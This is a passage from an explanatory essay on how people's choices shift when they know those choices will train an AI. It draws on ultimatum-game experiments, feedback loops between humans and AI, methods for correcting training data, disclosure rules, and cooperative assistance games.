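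An AI that makes everyone the same offer might not change its behaviour. The Californian students in Calvillo and Burgeno's second study accepted 45% of $3 offers, 79% of $4 offers and 96% of $5 offers. A proposer facing them would keep an average of $3.15 by offering $3, $4.74 by offering $4 and $4.80 by offering $5. If knowing about the training cut acceptance of $3 offers from 45% to 35%, the AI would still do best by offering $5. If a slightly more lenient group accepted 82% of $4 offers, the AI would do best by offering $4, but it would switch to $5 if acceptance fell below 80%. For this kind of AI, the drop in acceptance of $4 offers in the second 2023 experiment matters more than the bigger drop for unfair offers.

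### An AI that answers offers for her

Suppose the AI accepts or rejects deals on her behalf. If it has learned an α of 0.75, it turns down $2. If the proposer won't improve the offer, she loses $2 and the proposer loses $8. She should not mind this much, because under her original α of 0.33 the unfairness of a $2 offer cancels the value of the money. But the AI also turns down $2.50, which is a real loss to her because that offer has a value of about 0.8 under the formula (2.5 − 0.33 × 5).

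Against a selfish proposer who knows its limit, though, the strict AI earns her a dollar more than a lenient one would. Suppose every proposer wants to offer as little as possible, and a fraction k of them know her AI's limit while the rest offer $2. The strict AI rejects the $2 offers and earns her an average of 3k dollars, while a lenient one would earn her $2. She does better with the strict AI only if more than two thirds of proposers know its limit. People may also treat her AI differently from how they would treat her. Dvorak and colleagues pooled cases in which a person had delegated a decision to AI with cases in which AI decided by random draw, and found that people facing AI made choices that lowered payoffs in all five games.

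Proposers who don't know the limit at first could learn it from refusals. Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, simulated this in a population of 100 human proposers and 100 human responders, with AI agents added on either side. Proposers could offer half the money or a tenth of it. Lenient responders took either offer and strict ones refused the tenth. From time to time a simulated human, A, compared earnings with somebody in the same role, B, and copied B's strategy with probability

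1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (B's payoff − A's payoff)))

When β is near zero, people copy each other almost at random. When it is large, they nearly always copy whoever earns more.

Responders always accept an offer of half, which leaves the proposer with 0.5. A low offer leaves the proposer with 0.9 if the responder is lenient and nothing otherwise, so it earns more on average when more than about 56% of responders are lenient. Adding strict AI responders lowers the share who are lenient. In the simulation, one strict AI responder was enough to bring both human groups to full fairness when β was 0.1, but it took about 58 when β was 100. AI proposers that always offered half were less effective, and at the highest β they had no effect, because a generous offer gives a responder no reason to be strict.

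The simulation supports the idea that refusals by AI can change what proposers offer, but it had no human participants, and Song and colleagues fixed the AI agents' strictness in advance instead of letting them learn it. It also provides little evidence about the extra dollar, because an AI with an α of 0.33 and one with an α of 0.75 would behave identically in the main version, both refusing a tenth and accepting half. The two would differ only if the low offer were 20% or more, and fairness became less common as the researchers raised the low offer from 10% towards 30%.

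The researchers also tried an AI proposer that predicts each responder's limit, offers half to the strict ones and offers a tenth to everyone else. About eight of these were enough at the highest β. These proposers work by paying strict people more, so that others copy the strict people. The AI proposer in the illustration does something similar when it offers $3 to the person with the higher α. This result assumes that the AI predicts perfectly, and it is less robust than the one for fixed agents. Across the settings tested, almost complete fairness emerged in about 50% of cases, compared with 88% for mixtures of fixed AI proposers and responders.

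### A system that learned altruism from a game

The onion-soup study by Oliveira and colleagues shows how a shift in people's behaviour could affect a real AI system beyond the task it was trained on. On a scale where having a resource oneself is worth 1, the AI agent trained on Latino players valued the other player's having it at 0.27, and the agent trained on White players valued it at 0.08. The researchers manually transferred these values to a new task, in which an agent with a regular income decides at each step whether to give one unit of money to a poorer agent. The agent trained on Latino players gave more often. Anything that had changed how people shared onions would also have changed these donations, although no player saw the donation task.

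What the players knew therefore matters. They ticked a consent box, answered questions about themselves and practised the game, but they didn't know that their partner was a bot. The paper doesn't report whether they knew that their play would train an AI. If they didn't know, the agents learned how people treat a partner they believe is human when they aren't trying to teach anyone. If they did know, some may have shared to set an example. Sharing would have lost them points but no money, since every Prolific player earned a flat $2 for about ten minutes.

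The agents learned a modest cultural difference, about 0.4 standard deviations based on the published test statistic. This is close to the size of the training effect on unfair offers in the first 2023 ultimatum experiment. The games are too different to assume that the effect would be the same in both, but a training effect of that size in only one group could create or hide an apparent cultural difference like this one. If both groups knew about the training and reacted equally, the difference between them would remain and only the overall level would be wrong.

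Oliveira and colleagues propose having Latino and White participants do the donation task themselves and comparing them with the agents, which would catch some errors of this kind. The comparison would also help with the gender imbalance between the groups. Women made up 78% of the White group and 52% of the Latino group, and the researchers name gender as a possible influence on sharing.

### Which choice the AI should learn

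Calling 0.75 an error assumes that 0.33 was right. Which number is right matters for an AI that acts on her behalf or sets terms for other people, but not for an AI proposer that only tries to keep as much as possible, because it only needs to predict what she will accept next time. Here, her "untold choice" is what she chooses without hearing of any training, and her "told choice" is what she chooses knowing about it.

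Treiman and colleagues lean towards the view that people's choices reflect their preferences better when they haven't been told about the training. They wrote in 2023 that behaviour during training "does not necessarily align with baseline preferences", and in 2024 they described the change in behaviour as a problem for algorithms that aim to represent human preferences without bias. The argument for this view is that someone who doesn't know about the training has only the immediate outcome to consider. Once she knows, her answers are also a way to influence the AI, and a system that treats them as plain preferences will get her preferences wrong.

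People can choose carelessly when they haven't been told that their choices will train an AI. A participant may accept $2 because she is in a hurry and the bonus is ten cents, without wanting an AI to offer strangers $2 as a result. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, point out that medical AI usually learns from past human decisions, which can include systematic misdiagnoses. A doctor who hears that her diagnoses will train a system might check them more carefully, which would make them better to train on. Treiman and colleagues worry instead that doctors may train an AI to confirm what they already think.

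It is also unclear whether the choices of people who weren't told about the training count as unbiased, because researchers have used "bias" in two senses. In the 2024 paper, it means a departure from how people would normally act. In 2025, Treiman and colleagues used it to mean refusing unfair offers when accepting them would have paid more. In that second sense, the choices of people who weren't told are biased too, since people who have never heard of AI training also refuse low offers. Removing the first kind of bias gives an α of 0.33, while removing the second gives an α of zero.

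Another view is that an AI should learn from the choices people make when told those choices will train it, because these are the choices they endorse as a rule for others. The second 2023 experiment, in which people gave up money to train an AI that only others would face, is good evidence for this. If someone knows how their choice will affect strangers and gives up money to make it, we would usually call that a considered judgement.

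People were just as strict in the version that TRIADS describes, where nobody in the study would meet the AI. Their refusals are therefore hard to see as rules for others, unless they had people outside the study in mind. If the choices people make when told they are training an AI count as endorsements, then so does what Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Even the rules people sincerely endorse can conflict. Treiman and colleagues give the example of donated kidneys, where people disagree about how much weight to give waiting time, age and urgency. An AI that learned everyone's rule would still have to choose among them.

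Preferences depend on the setting, so perhaps neither choice is the baseline. Stakes, practice and the identity of the proposer affect what responders accept. Oliveira and colleagues cite a study of the trust game, another game about sharing money, in which Maasai men in East Africa played differently when the experimenter framed the game in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. It would be odd to say that only one framing revealed what these men really wanted. On this view, 0.33 and 0.75 are both correct, and the developer should use whichever comes from the setting most like the one where the AI will work.

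Often nobody has recorded people's choices in the setting where the AI will be used. For example, a woman whose AI bargains for her is neither training an AI nor in the position of a responder who was told nothing about training, and nobody has recorded what she would want. The second session is a bigger problem for the view that the setting determines preferences. If it did, people should return to their old choices when the training ends, but the trainers who came back for that session did not. Counting a person's history as part of the setting would explain this, but it would explain any other choice equally well, so the view would no longer help a developer decide anything.

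Which choices a developer should train on depends partly on the AI's job. If the AI acts for one person, the developer can show her what happens under a $2 limit and a $3 limit and ask which she prefers. If it sets terms for strangers, the choice she made knowing it would train an AI is the better one to use, because her other choice wasn't about them, but it is still only one person's opinion.

### Annotators, who always know

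Developers pay annotators to label data or rate an AI's answers. Annotators always know they are training a model, so there are no uninformed annotators to compare them with. None of the ultimatum experiments tested annotators, though the 2023 participants came from Prolific, which also supplied two thirds of the players whose choices trained the altruism agents.

The effect could be larger or smaller among annotators. A responder loses money each time she refuses an offer, while an annotator who marks down an answer she disapproves of usually loses nothing. People who will give up a few cents to teach an AI fairness should be at least as willing to do it for free. But many annotators follow written guidelines, which leave less room for their own standards, and they may also stop thinking about the purpose of the work. In the 2026 consent experiments, people who agreed to train an AI without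 reading how it would learn behaved much like people who knew of no training. An annotator who has rated a thousand items may be in a similar frame of mind.

The wording of the task probably matters too. An annotator asked how the AI ought to answer might pick a blunt reply over a flattering one, even if she would have enjoyed receiving the flattering one herself. Her choice is useful to a developer who wants to know how the AI should behave, but it is the wrong data for predicting which reply users will like. Asking more annotators the same question won't fix that.

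### When the untold choice has changed too

Return to the woman whose limit rose from $2 to $3. A suspicious developer invites her and the other trainers back and announces that the training is over, hoping to see their untold choices. If they all still hold out for $3, α is 0.75 in both sessions, and he concludes that the training made no difference. More generally, if the training changed behaviour by an amount G and a fraction r of the change remains, comparing the two sessions will show a change of only

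(1 − r) × G

If the shift is $1 and 80% of it remains, he would see a difference of 20 cents. People who have never trained an AI would give him a better baseline, but they may be hard to find among users of services that have trained AI on their behavior for years.

The lasting change also makes it harder to say that her real choice is the one she makes when she doesn't expect to train an AI, because she set both the $2 limit before the training and the $3 limit after it without that expectation. Treiman and colleagues describe the new behaviour as a habit that deviates from how people would normally act, but if the habit lasts for years, it becomes how she normally acts. An AI that learned 0.75 would then predict her correctly, while one that a careful developer had trained on her earlier choices would offer $2, which she would reject. If the habit fades in a month, her earlier choices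 are the better guide. We can't tell from a single later session how long it will last.

### People who take on an AI's bias

An AI can also influence people's choices. Vicente and Matute had people judge whether tissue samples showed a fictitious disease. Each sample contained dark and light cells, and the correct answer depended on which colour was more common. Some participants saw recommendations from a supposed AI, which were right for most samples but always wrong for those with 40% dark and 60% light cells.

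In the second experiment, with 199 participants, people who had the AI's help misclassified 35% of these samples, compared with 6% for people who worked alone. After the recommendations stopped, the group that had been helped still misclassified 18%, compared with 5% for the other group. The helped group also tended to classify new samples, which had equal numbers of dark and light cells, in the direction of the AI's mistake. In the third experiment, the error rate fell only from 37% to 33% when the help ended, even though about 81% of participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice.

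Vicente and Matute write that the influence lasts into the long term, but they didn't test this. The unassisted phase came straight after the assisted one and consisted of 25 or 40 samples. Their participants were students and online volunteers, not doctors.

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, first measured bias in the people who supplied the training data. Fifty participants looked briefly at groups of 12 faces and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were sad, but participants called 53% of all the groups sad. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it called 65% of new groups sad. New participants then did the task, seeing the network's answer after giving their own. Their initial answers went from 51% sad in the first block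 to 61% in the last. When people learned from other people's answers instead, the bias did not grow.

The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct labels with a 3% tilt towards sad, its answers had a 3% tilt as well. When they trained it on random labels with the same tilt, it called every group sad, because the best way to predict random labels is to always give the slightly more common answer.

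The same thing could happen with ultimatum data. Suppose 55% of people accept a $3 offer when they haven't been told their choices will train an AI, and 45% accept it when they have. An AI that copies these rates would accept $3 offers ten percentage points less often in the second case. An AI that always gives the most common answer would accept every $3 offer in the first case and refuse every one in the second. If that AI then advised people on which offers to accept, and they adopted its standard, their choices would train the next AI to be even stricter.

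Nobody has run that whole loop with the ultimatum game. The evidence for its parts comes from different tasks, and Glickman and Sharot stopped at the third group and did not train another network on its answers. Questions about faces and tissue samples have correct answers, so deferring to a system that seems better at the task can be sensible. People may defer less about what is fair, although Zhang and colleagues' participants adopted another person's standard of fairness after a short time.

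A loop can also improve people's judgments. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, participants estimated what share of a field of dots was moving to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An AI that passes on a $3 standard could be spreading a bias or an improvement, depending on which choice it should have learned. The formula limits how far the strictness could go, since no value of α makes a responder refuse an even split.

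## How to measure the change and allow for it

A developer who suspects that people chose differently because they were training an AI can measure the change and subtract it, use choices people made for other reasons, ensure that what the AI learns affects the people training it, or build an AI that takes into account that people are teaching it. Treiman and colleagues have measured the change in the ultimatum game and varied whether trainers would face the AI themselves. Nobody appears to have used the results to correct an AI's training data and then checked whether the AI learned people's preferences more accurately.

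### Randomising what people know

The developer randomly splits participants into a group that is told about the training and a group that isn't. Both groups respond to the same offers for the same money. He then subtracts one group's acceptance rate from the other's for each size of offer. The rates in this table are invented.

| Offer out of $10 | Informed group accepts | Uninformed group accepts | Correction |
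|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 20% | 30% | +10 points |
| $3 | 40% | 55% | +15 points |
| $4 | 70% | 78% | +8 points |
| $5 | 96% | 96% | 0 |

Next, he adds the corrections to other records from people who knew about the training. If they accepted 44% of $3 offers, he estimates that they would normally accept 59%. Each offer amount needs its own correction, because adding the average of about 8 points to every amount would put acceptance of $5 offers at 104%.

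If the uninformed group is large enough, its choices can be used to train the AI directly. The correction is more useful when the experiment is small and there is a large store of older records. But a small experiment gives an uncertain correction. With 500 people in each group, each answering one $3 offer, the 95% confidence interval for the 15-point correction runs from about 9 to 21 points.

The method assumes that knowing about the training had the same effect in the experiment as in the older records. The effect may have been smaller in the older records if they come from people who clicked past a consent notice, since people who did so in the 2026 experiments barely changed their choices. Correcting those records using an experiment that reminded participants in every round would then make the people in them look more lenient than they were.

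A correction that is accurate on average can still be wrong for individuals. Suppose half the participants accept 40% of $3 offers whether or not they know about the training, and the other half accept 70% when they don't know and 40% when they do. The average is 55% without that knowledge and 40% with it, as in the table. Everyone accepts 40% in the informed records, so the developer corrects everyone to 55%. That is 15 points too high for half of them and 15 points too low for the rest.

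Correcting for each group separately can help if the developer knows which groups react more strongly. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, looked for such differences with a music player they had built. They analysed data from 657 people, who each listened to randomly chosen songs in two five-minute sessions. Some participants expected personal recommendations at the end, while others were told only that the researchers wanted to learn what the general population likes. Among people who often used music services, those expecting recommendations liked or disliked 4.7 more songs than those who weren't. The difference was 1.5 songs among people who rarely used such services (p = 0.03 for the gap between the two effects). The researchers compared several groups and behaviours, so this gap could be due to chance.

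Cen and colleagues also point out that people who habitually try to steer their recommendations may do so in a control group too, which would make the measured effect too small. The same could happen in the ultimatum game if control participants had picked up stricter habits from training AI elsewhere.

To correct each person separately, the developer has to observe them both with and without the training. He should record their choices before telling them about the training, since the change can outlast the training. He also needs a group that plays both sessions without hearing about any training, because practice alone can change how people respond. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure* (2026) applies similar reasoning to people who alter their data in response to a decision rule. Two people who started out different can look identical after adapting, so a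 decision-maker can tell them apart only by recording their data before they adapt.

### Using choices people made for other reasons

A developer could also train the AI on choices people made for other purposes, such as tips or answers from old ultimatum experiments. The developer then has to assume that these people weren't trying to influence an algorithm, and that what they wanted in that setting is a good guide to what they want from the AI.

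The first assumption is doubtful for much of what people do online. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) reports a survey in which most users said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to shape their own recommendations. Some had tried to influence what other people saw. One participant saved a TikTok video by a woman raising money for a personal cause so that it would reach more people. In the survey that followed the music experiment, nearly half said they adapt their behaviour to algorithms, and some said they ignore content they like to avoid getting too much of it.

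Everyday choices may also reveal little about what people consider fair. A shopper who pays an unfair delivery fee may not mind it, or may not have noticed it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes this problem for robots that learn from demonstrations, which can't show whether a person gave something low priority or just overlooked it. The paper proposes that the robot ask for further demonstrations to fill the gap. But a responder in the ultimatum game who is asked for more examples would learn that she is teaching an AI, which the developer was trying to keep from her.

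### Consent and disclosure rules

Training an AI on people's choices without telling them conflicts with informed consent. Treiman and colleagues note that privacy regulations increasingly require organisations to disclose AI training and get people's explicit consent.

The General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, generally requires an organisation that collects personal data from someone to tell them what it will use the data for, and to tell them again before using it for a new purpose. Consent is only one of six legal grounds for using the data. A company can also rely on its "legitimate interests" if the person's rights and interests don't outweigh them. A company may therefore be able to train an AI on people's data without their consent, but it generally still has to tell them, and being told is what changed people's choices in the ultimatum game.

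One compromise is to record people's choices first, then explain the training and ask for permission before using the data. This is difficult for a company that planned the training from the start, because it generally has to disclose that purpose when it collects the data. The people who give permission may also differ from those who refuse. Suppose 50 people accept a $3 offer and 50 reject it. If 45 of those who accepted and 30 of those who rejected it give permission, the acceptance rate in the data rises from 50% to 60%.

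Another compromise is to tell everyone at the start that the session has two parts and only the second will train an AI. Participants could then consent with full information, and the first part would provide a baseline. This works only if they believe that nobody will train an AI on the first part and don't use it to practise the choices they want to teach the AI. The developer could use the baseline to measure the change, but training an AI on it would break the promise to participants.

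### Making people live with what the AI learns

People may teach an AI a strict standard partly because someone else will lose the money. A developer can change this by having the AI bargain with the trainer's own money. A trainer who teaches it to refuse $2 offers then loses $2 each time it turns one down. But to choose sensibly, she has to foresee what the AI will learn from her and how that will affect her later.

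Giving her a stake also gives her a new reason to change her choices. Suppose a selfish responder gets an offer of $2 from an AI, and refusing it would add 50 cents to every later offer. She accepts if there are no later rounds, would break even by refusing if there are four, and refuses if there are five or more. Her answer depends on how many rounds she expects to play, so the developer learns little about whether she minds getting $2.

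The music experiment suggests that a personal stake changes behaviour. Participants who expected personal recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs than the others, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and made 6.9 more clicks on the player's other controls. They also spent less time on each song. Cen and colleagues argue that a wish to please the researchers can't fully explain these differences, because nobody had told participants that clicks on the other controls mattered. But all participants knew that the researchers would learn from their choices, so the experiment had no comparison group without training.

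In the second 2023 ultimatum experiment, people with a stake still did not choose as they ordinarily would. This was a weak test of the remedy because trainers could benefit from teaching the AI to make fair offers. The 2025 experiments were a better test because strictness would have cost trainers money later, but the trainers' refusals alone don't show whether the stake made them less strict.

A related approach is to remove the reward for exaggerating. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers how labellers, whose judgements developers use to train an AI, might misreport their preferences to pull it towards what they want. A training method is strategyproof if no labeller can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report.

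Using the median answer instead of the average can remove people's reason to exaggerate. Suppose three people want an AI's lowest acceptable offer to be $2, $3 and $4. If the AI uses the average, its minimum is $3, but the third person can raise that to $4 by claiming to want $7. If it uses the median, its minimum is $3 whether she reports $4 or $7, so she has no reason to exaggerate. The developer can then learn how she wants the AI to behave, but not what she would accept herself if her choices weren't used for training, which may be less.

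### Treating the person as a teacher

A developer can build an AI that expects people to teach it, instead of trying to prevent the teaching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes learning as a game in which a person and a robot share the person's reward. Only the person knows what she values, and the robot has to infer it from her actions. She has a reason to teach the robot because it earns her more reward when it understands her values better.

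In their example, the person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, which are worth 1.02, while one of each would be worth 1. The robot concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own items but gains her 4.1 on the robot's.

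A person who prefers staples should make one of each whenever

1 + 50 > 92 × (1 − θ)

The left side is what she gets from one of each followed by 50 of each, and the right side is what she gets from 2 staples followed by 90 more. The condition holds when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. By the same reasoning, a person who prefers paperclips should make one of each when θ is below about 0.554. A robot that expects her to ignore it would conclude from one of each that θ is exactly 0.5.

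Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then simulated a robot learning to navigate a grid, using 500 random sets of values. The robot performed better after demonstrations designed to teach it than after demonstrations that earned the most reward. They concluded that designers should expect experienced users to teach. Their experiments had no human participants, but in the same year Ho and colleagues found that people do demonstrate differently when teaching.

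In the ultimatum game, an AI that expects people to teach it would infer less from a refusal. Suppose strict and lenient people are equally common. Strict people refuse a $2 offer 90% of the time, whether or not they are teaching. Lenient people refuse it 10% of the time normally and 50% of the time when teaching. After one refusal, an AI that expects no teaching would calculate a 90% chance that the person is strict (90/(90 + 10)), while an AI that expects teaching would calculate a 64% chance (90/(90 + 50)).

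The developer still has to measure how much teaching changes people's answers, for example with a randomised experiment, and decide what those people are trying to teach. In the office-supply game, the person conveys her own values, but a responder may teach a stricter standard than she lives by. The game also assumes that the person and the robot want the same outcome, which fits an AI that bargains for her but not an AI proposer that tries to keep her money for its owner.

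### When the AI is wrong about teaching

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call a person literal if she is just doing the task and pedagogic if she is teaching. They asked whether it is worse to mistake a literal person for a pedagogic one or the reverse.

In their example, a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass, and already knows that the pavement is allowed. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to use either, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is fine. If grass is not allowed, both keep to the pavement. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees someone on the pavement. If it expects a literal person, it calculates a 67% chance that grass is forbidden (1/(1 + ½)). If it expects a pedagogic person, it becomes certain that grass is forbidden, which is a serious mistake if the person happened to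 choose the pavement.

Milli and Dragan proved that expecting teaching wrongly is never the better of the two mistakes in any game where the person and robot share the same payoff. The proof compares four pairs, from best to worst, although neighbouring pairs can tie:

1. A pedagogic person with a robot that expects teaching.
2. A pedagogic person with a robot that expects none.
3. A literal person with a robot that expects none.
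4. A literal person with a robot that expects teaching.

The first pair does at least as well as the second because its robot responds as well as possible to a pedagogic person. The second does at least as well as the third because its person changes her behaviour only in ways that help the robot. The third does at least as well as the fourth because its robot responds as well as possible to a literal person.

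They then tested the robots on data from the coloured-tile experiment by Ho and colleagues. Each robot had to infer which of the eight combinations of safe and dangerous colours was correct. The robot that expected teaching did significantly worse with literal people than the robot that expected no teaching did with people who were teaching. More surprisingly, even with people who were teaching, the robot that expected no teaching did slightly better than the one that expected it, though not significantly.

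One reason may be that some people don't teach when asked to. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who were just doing the task, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mix, the accuracy of the robot that used the pedagogic model fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the other robot's accuracy hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, because the robot that used the pedagogic model was still the more accurate one in the simulation.

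A more accurate model of human behaviour did not solve the problem either. Milli and Dragan show why with nine observations, three from type A and six from type B. One of the As and two of the Bs give the same ambiguous answer. A model with those rates, one in three for each type, predicts the answers best. But if the robot starts by treating A and B as equally likely, an ambiguous answer leaves it at 50–50, even though two of the three such answers came from Bs. A model that has the right rate for As but wrongly expects Bs to give that answer two times in three puts the chance of a B at two thirds, which is correct.

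For an AI that bargains on someone's behalf, these results favour assuming that people weren't trying to teach it, unless there is good evidence that they were. The results don't settle whether to assume this for an AI proposer, whose owner gains when the responder accepts less.

### Newer versions of the cooperative game

Later researchers have made these cooperative games, now usually called assistance games, more practical. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes an AI that helps people build houses in the video game *Minecraft*, where there are more than 10^400 possible goals. It helped real players build houses it had not seen in training. If it builds the walls too tall and the player breaks one block, it infers the right height and removes the other extra blocks. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) covers repeated interaction in which both sides learn. In its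 methods, the human changes strategy rarely while the assistant adapts quickly.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, offer a partial answer to Milli and Dragan. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will add one more each. One shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants the first shape and places her block at the side. A person who wanted the second shape and ignored the robot would do so half the time. If the robot began with a probability of b that she wants the first shape, a literal reading raises it to at most

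2b ÷ (1 + b)

With b at 20%, the result is only 33%, so the robot puts its block on top and builds the wrong shape. She can't prevent this, because placing her own block on top would also spoil the shape she wants. A robot that expects her to signal with her move takes a block on the side to mean the first shape and one on top to mean the second, so it builds what she wants.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works when each goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by signalling. They tested the method only on the block-building example, with no human participants, and the robot became nearly certain of the goal only when the modelled person reliably chose the best signal. The ultimatum game doesn't meet the second condition, because a responder who refuses $2 to send a signal loses that $2.
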